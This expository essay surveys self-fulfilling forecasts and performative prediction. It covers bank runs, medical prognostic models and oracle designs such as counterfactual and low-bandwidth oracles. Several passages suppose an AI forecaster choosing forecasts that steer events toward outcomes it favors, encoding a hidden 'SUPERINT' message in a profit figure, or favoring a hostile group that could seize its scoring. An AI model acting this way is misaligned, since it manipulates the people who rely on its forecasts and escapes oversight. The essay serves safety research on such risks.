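Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run if the forecaster publishes 5%, and a 95% chance if the forecaster publishes 95%. Both forecasts are equally accurate. Across 100 such banks, publishing 5% leads to about five runs and publishing 95% leads to about 95, yet an auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find no fault in either record.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely a startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if reported, so the AI's choice among them partly decides the startup's future. Heitzig doesn't object to the influence itself, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer. The danger is that a capable system could learn to choose the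 self-consistent answer that brings about the outcome it favors.

The only self-consistent forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. In the forum post *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a charity a check for £1,000,000. The donor asks the charity to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of zero. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original check makes no difference in either case. Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction may have no connection to what would have happened without it, and can be arbitrarily bad.

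The argument depends on the prediction strongly influencing the gift. Each extra pound in the prediction adds a pound to the gift, so the charity's error never shrinks as it revises the prediction. If each extra pound added only 90 pence, and a prediction of £1,000,000 still led to a gift of £999,999, the self-consistent prediction would be £999,990. In general, if the response has a slope of at most L, with L below 1, a prediction that misses its outcome by d is at most d/(1 − L) away from the self-consistent prediction.

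Armstrong doubts that many donors behave like this, and thinks most real self-fulfilling predictions only tip situations that could have gone either way. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI forecasts zero profit for a healthy company, the owner may assume it has foreseen some disaster and close the business, which makes the forecast true. A forecast of $10 million might persuade the same owner to stake everything on one risky project. Armstrong fears that an AI could learn such manipulation gradually, starting with ordinary forecasts that change people's behavior only a little.

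### Accurate medical models that harm patients

Doctors often use a predicted outcome to choose the treatment that affects it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The center uses past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops giving them radiotherapy, but they are the patients it would have helped, because fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

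Suppose the center used to give every patient radiotherapy, and half of its patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 50% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. Without it, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumors do. Once the center follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, overall six-month survival falls from 55% to 40%.

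The model nevertheless appears to improve. Its AUC, a common measure of such models, rises from 0.55 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. If the center retrained the model on the new data, the model would predict 60% and 20%, and the center would treat the same patients. Both predictions would then be exactly right, making the harmful model performatively stable.

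Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is not rare. They considered a hospital with two groups of patients. The hospital had treated everyone or no one until a model led it to treat only one group. If the treatment never lowers either group's chance of a good outcome and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the model's AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, whatever its initial accuracy. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

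Under their assumptions, whether a change in the AUC is good news depends on who gets the treatment and who got it before.

| Patients treated under the model | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
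| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row describes a common aim of medical prediction, which is to find high-risk patients and give them preventive care they did not get before. If the care works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because the AUC fell would end a successful program.

Calibration is no better as a pass-or-fail test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes, so a useful model has to lose its calibration. The direction of the error is still informative. At the cancer center, 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumors survive, where the original model predicted 50%. But other changes in care could cause a similar drop, and retraining hides the evidence because the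 new model predicts 20%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. They argue that the best test is a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

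Self-fulfilling predictions can also prevent doctors from discovering their mistakes. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. These patients die whether or not the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the concern to patients who would have had the predicted outcome anyway, because the prediction still changed how it came about.

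The missing evidence may matter more as treatments improve. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If better machines could later save some of these patients, the hospital could not learn this from its records, because no patient below the cutoff would have received ECMO.

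### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

An answer that nobody reads cannot influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base their *counterfactual oracle* on this fact. A random device hides a small share of the answers from everyone. An automatic system later compares each hidden answer with the outcome and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule. If people see the answer, the reward is zero whatever the outcome.

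Let F be the quantity in question, o the AI's answer and E the event that the answer stays hidden. The AI's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The best answer is the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads the answer, so it cannot change that value. The AI therefore gains nothing by steering events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict profits perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published. For example, if a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network predicts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5.

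That error can be an advantage. In the warning example, the disaster is certain if nobody reads the forecast, so the AI predicts it. The officials then act and prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should be self-negating in this way.

The design limits the AI's training data and sometimes reduces safety. The AI learns only from hidden answers, so if 1% of answers are hidden, 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions. In the warning example, a disaster follows every hidden answer because the officials receive no warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. People then always see the answer, but this variant relies on the AI's model of that world.

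Several such AIs can undermine one another. If one AI's answer stays hidden and people ask another AI the same question, the first AI can predict that they will read the second AI's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that separate organizations would also have to hide their AIs' answers at the same times. Otherwise each AI could learn from outcomes that the others had influenced.

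Heitzig objects that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, an assumption that is false once someone does. This matters little to officials who want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but a founder who wants to know how investors will react to a forecast needs one that takes their reaction into account.

Wei Dai adds that the scoring rule does not guarantee that training will produce an AI that aims for low error on hidden answers. An AI that does care about its score might favor a hostile group that it expects to gain control of the scoring.

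### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can instead predict what would happen under each available action. For patients with fast-growing tumors, the cancer center's model would predict a 50% chance of survival with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it. If patients with slow-growing tumors survive equally often either way, doctors can see who needs the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind for treatment decisions. Building one requires either large randomized trials with detailed patient records or observational data that include every factor affecting both treatment and outcome. Each patient receives only one of the treatments, so doctors can never check a patient's whole forecast.

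*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommends conditional forecasts for public predictions too. It warns that a single gloomy forecast could cause panic or resignation, and suggests presenting several scenarios side by side.

Conditional forecasts work best when one decision-maker chooses among a few actions. They are less useful in a bank run, where the outcome depends on what thousands of depositors do. A forecaster can truthfully announce that the bank will survive if most depositors stay and fail if most leave. But each depositor still wants to know which will happen, and any answer can again be self-fulfilling.

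### Publishing the response or a set of answers

The forecaster could publish the whole response function, which gives the chance of a run after every possible forecast. Depositors and regulators would then see that forecasts of 5% and 95% would each be accurate if published, and the forecaster would not have to choose between them. But the forecaster would need to know how people react to forecasts that nobody has ever published. People would also react to the published function, which describes only their reactions to single forecasts.

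Heitzig considers the related idea of reporting every probability that some answer could bring about. This leaves the AI no choice about what to report, but the list is usually too broad to be useful. Also, if the AI announces the list, some of the probabilities on it generally can't come about.

Heitzig proposes reporting the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct however readers narrow it down. The calculation starts with the probability of the event if the AI gives no answer. It then adds the probability that would result from announcing each part of the set so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the process never ends, the set must also include the limits the values approach. A fixed-point theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, even if the response jumps. The theorem requires only that a larger set never allow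 fewer reactions, which is true here by construction.

In the warning example, the officials do nothing if they get no answer, so the set begins with 1. Announcing 1 makes them act, which adds 0 to the set. No other probability can occur, so the complete answer is "0 or 1". This is correct, but the officials can't use it to decide whether to act.

If the answer must be an interval, Heitzig shows that, under a mild assumption, its endpoints are the probability without any forecast and a self-consistent forecast. The startup's self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but 0.8 is precarious because repeated forecasting would move away from it, down to 0.1 or up to 0.9. If the startup's probability of success without a forecast is 0.5, the answer is then 0.1 to 0.5.

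The rule prevents the AI from choosing, but it gives a special role to whatever would have happened without a forecast. The founder never learns that 0.9 was also possible. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent number, but for the startup the announced set would cover at least the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The AI must also predict the reaction to every set it might announce, which is much harder than predicting the reaction to a single number.

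### Limiting what the forecaster can say

An operator can restrict which answers the AI can give. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list that people have judged safe in advance, such as "yes" and "no". This prevents hidden messages like the one in *Predicting perverse donors*, where an AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell "SUPERINT" if 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns the predicted profit.

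Even a yes-or-no answer can be self-fulfilling. Predicting that a bank will fail, for example, can be enough to start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They also warn against combining answers from several AIs. Even if every five-bit message is safe, five-bit messages from two AIs could combine into a dangerous ten-bit message.

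Limiting the audience reduces influence more directly. A bank supervisor who receives a forecast in confidence can prepare for a run without alarming depositors. But the supervisor may still respond abruptly at some threshold, and depositors lose information that might have protected them. Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating each model by how strongly it influences people and how serious the effects are, so operators can match safeguards to the danger.

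### Predictors without goals

Other proposals try to build an AI that predicts the world but has no goal of changing it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers using a language model as a general predictor, with the user specifying the conditions it should take as given. They picture the model as inferring hidden facts about the world and then predicting the most likely observations. A user could add the condition that nobody will read the forecast, which would imitate a counterfactual oracle without hiding any answers.

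The model may interpret such a condition in an unexpected way, and nobody can check a forecast about a world that never existed. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that knowing a model was trained to predict is not enough to know how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. No use of it would be safe without a reliable account of how it generalizes.

Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI* program, set out in 2025, also aims for systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea through *consequence-invariant* training, in which the real effects of the AI's answers must not affect how it learns. Developers therefore cannot reward the AI for what its forecasts bring about. They also cannot choose among saved versions of the model by their errors after deployment, because the version with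 the smallest error might be the one that steers events best. These restrictions deprive developers of a useful source of feedback.

The AI may still predict how people will react to its answers. If several answers are self-consistent, meaning that each would match the outcome it causes, a separate part of the system called the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can choose one that comes close.

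This moves the choice out of the trained predictor, but someone still has to decide which criteria to use. The closest match can be a bad choice. In the warning example, with forecasts in whole percentages, the closest match is 0.41, which prevents every disaster, but if the threshold is 0.6, the closest match is 0.60, which prevents none.

Auditors could instead choose the self-consistent forecast with the best consequences. Fybish and Susnjak report Donal Khosrowi's objection that letting values shape predictions may make them less credible. But Khosrowi also rejects trying to cancel out all influence, since that may sacrifice its benefits. Heitzig would replace the auditors' choice with the smallest self-consistent set. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves open whether training could pass through a dangerous stage before it produces an honest predictor.

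### Measuring influence by randomizing

An operator choosing a safe forecast needs to know how people respond to different forecasts, but ordinary records may not show this, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A lender's model normally gives the same score to everyone with the same features, so if applicants with high risk scores default more often, the cause may be either their finances or the high interest rates that the scores led to.

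For example, suppose the outcome is x + 0.5p, where x is a feature and p is the prediction, and the model always predicts p = x. The outcome is then always 1.5x, which equals 1.5p, so more data of the same kind cannot show how much of the outcome is due to the feature and how much to the prediction. Adding random noise to the predictions makes it possible to separate the two effects, because people with the same x then receive different values of p.

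Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran tests using census data and simulated responses. They found that when the recorded predictions contained even a small amount of noise, ordinary supervised learning could forecast the outcomes under a new model about as well as if it had been trained on that model's own data.

Less noise means the operator needs more data. With the biased coin, a forecaster could publish 0.6 or 0.8 at random and see heads 68% or 74% of the time, respectively. Dividing the 0.06 difference in frequency by the 0.2 difference in forecasts gives the slope of 0.3. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1, the forecaster needs about 1,000 tosses at each forecast. With forecasts of 0.69 and 0.71, the forecaster needs about 100,000 at each.

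An operator can sometimes measure how predictions affect outcomes without randomizing them. If the model gives only a few distinct predictions, the operator can compare people just on either side of a boundary, as in the Wisconsin study. It can also help if the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Both methods require that the features and the prediction have separate effects on the outcome that add together. Like the analysis of randomized predictions, they also assume that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else's outcome, which is false in a bank run.

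*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a model's predictions have any influence. The test temporarily replaces the predictions with a fixed label for each group of cases, swaps the labels at regular intervals and checks whether the groups grow or shrink in step with the swaps. In simulations without any influence, it gave a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also became less sensitive as the real model handled more of the cases, so a reliable test requires giving many people uninformative labels.

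### The fairness of predictions drawn by chance

When a lender randomizes its predictions, a borrower can get a random interest rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations currently prevent lenders from running such an experiment. A trial that randomizes which caregivers can see a model's predictions is easier to defend, because no patient receives a random prediction. Patients still get different care by chance, but the trial ends, and its results can improve care for later patients.

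A stable mixture has to keep randomizing as long as it is used. In the earlier hospital example, mixing forecasts of 0.499 and 0.500 leaves a random 60% of patients without effective follow-up care, and half of all patients return to the hospital. If the forecaster published 0.500 for everyone, only 20% would return.

A lottery can be fair if the hospital has enough follow-up care for only 40% of equally needy patients. But the hospital should hold the lottery openly, not disguise it as a difference in medical risk. The unfairness is greatest where the response jumps, because two almost identical numbers lead to very different treatment. These are also the cases where stability may require randomizing.

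The table compares the main cases for a convex loss and a bounded set of models. Weak influence means that the influence ratio is below 1 and the loss is also smooth and strongly convex.

| How people respond | Does a stable prediction exist? | Can the operator find it? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes | Yes, by ordinary training | It cannot affect the outcome |
| Continuously, weak influence | Yes, exactly one | Yes, by retraining | Not necessarily: with a ratio of 0.98, forecasts can still move a risk from 1% to 99% |
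| Continuously, strong influence | Yes, at least one | Easily for a single forecast, but the search can be intractable for many parameters | It depends on which one the search finds |
| Abruptly, at a threshold | Perhaps not a single one, but a nearly stable mixture does | A mixture, yes, by retraining on all past data | Not necessarily: the mixture may allow avoidable harm and treat similar people differently |
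| With several self-consistent forecasts | Yes, more than one | Retraining may find one, depending on where it starts | Only if someone compares the consequences and a harmless one exists |
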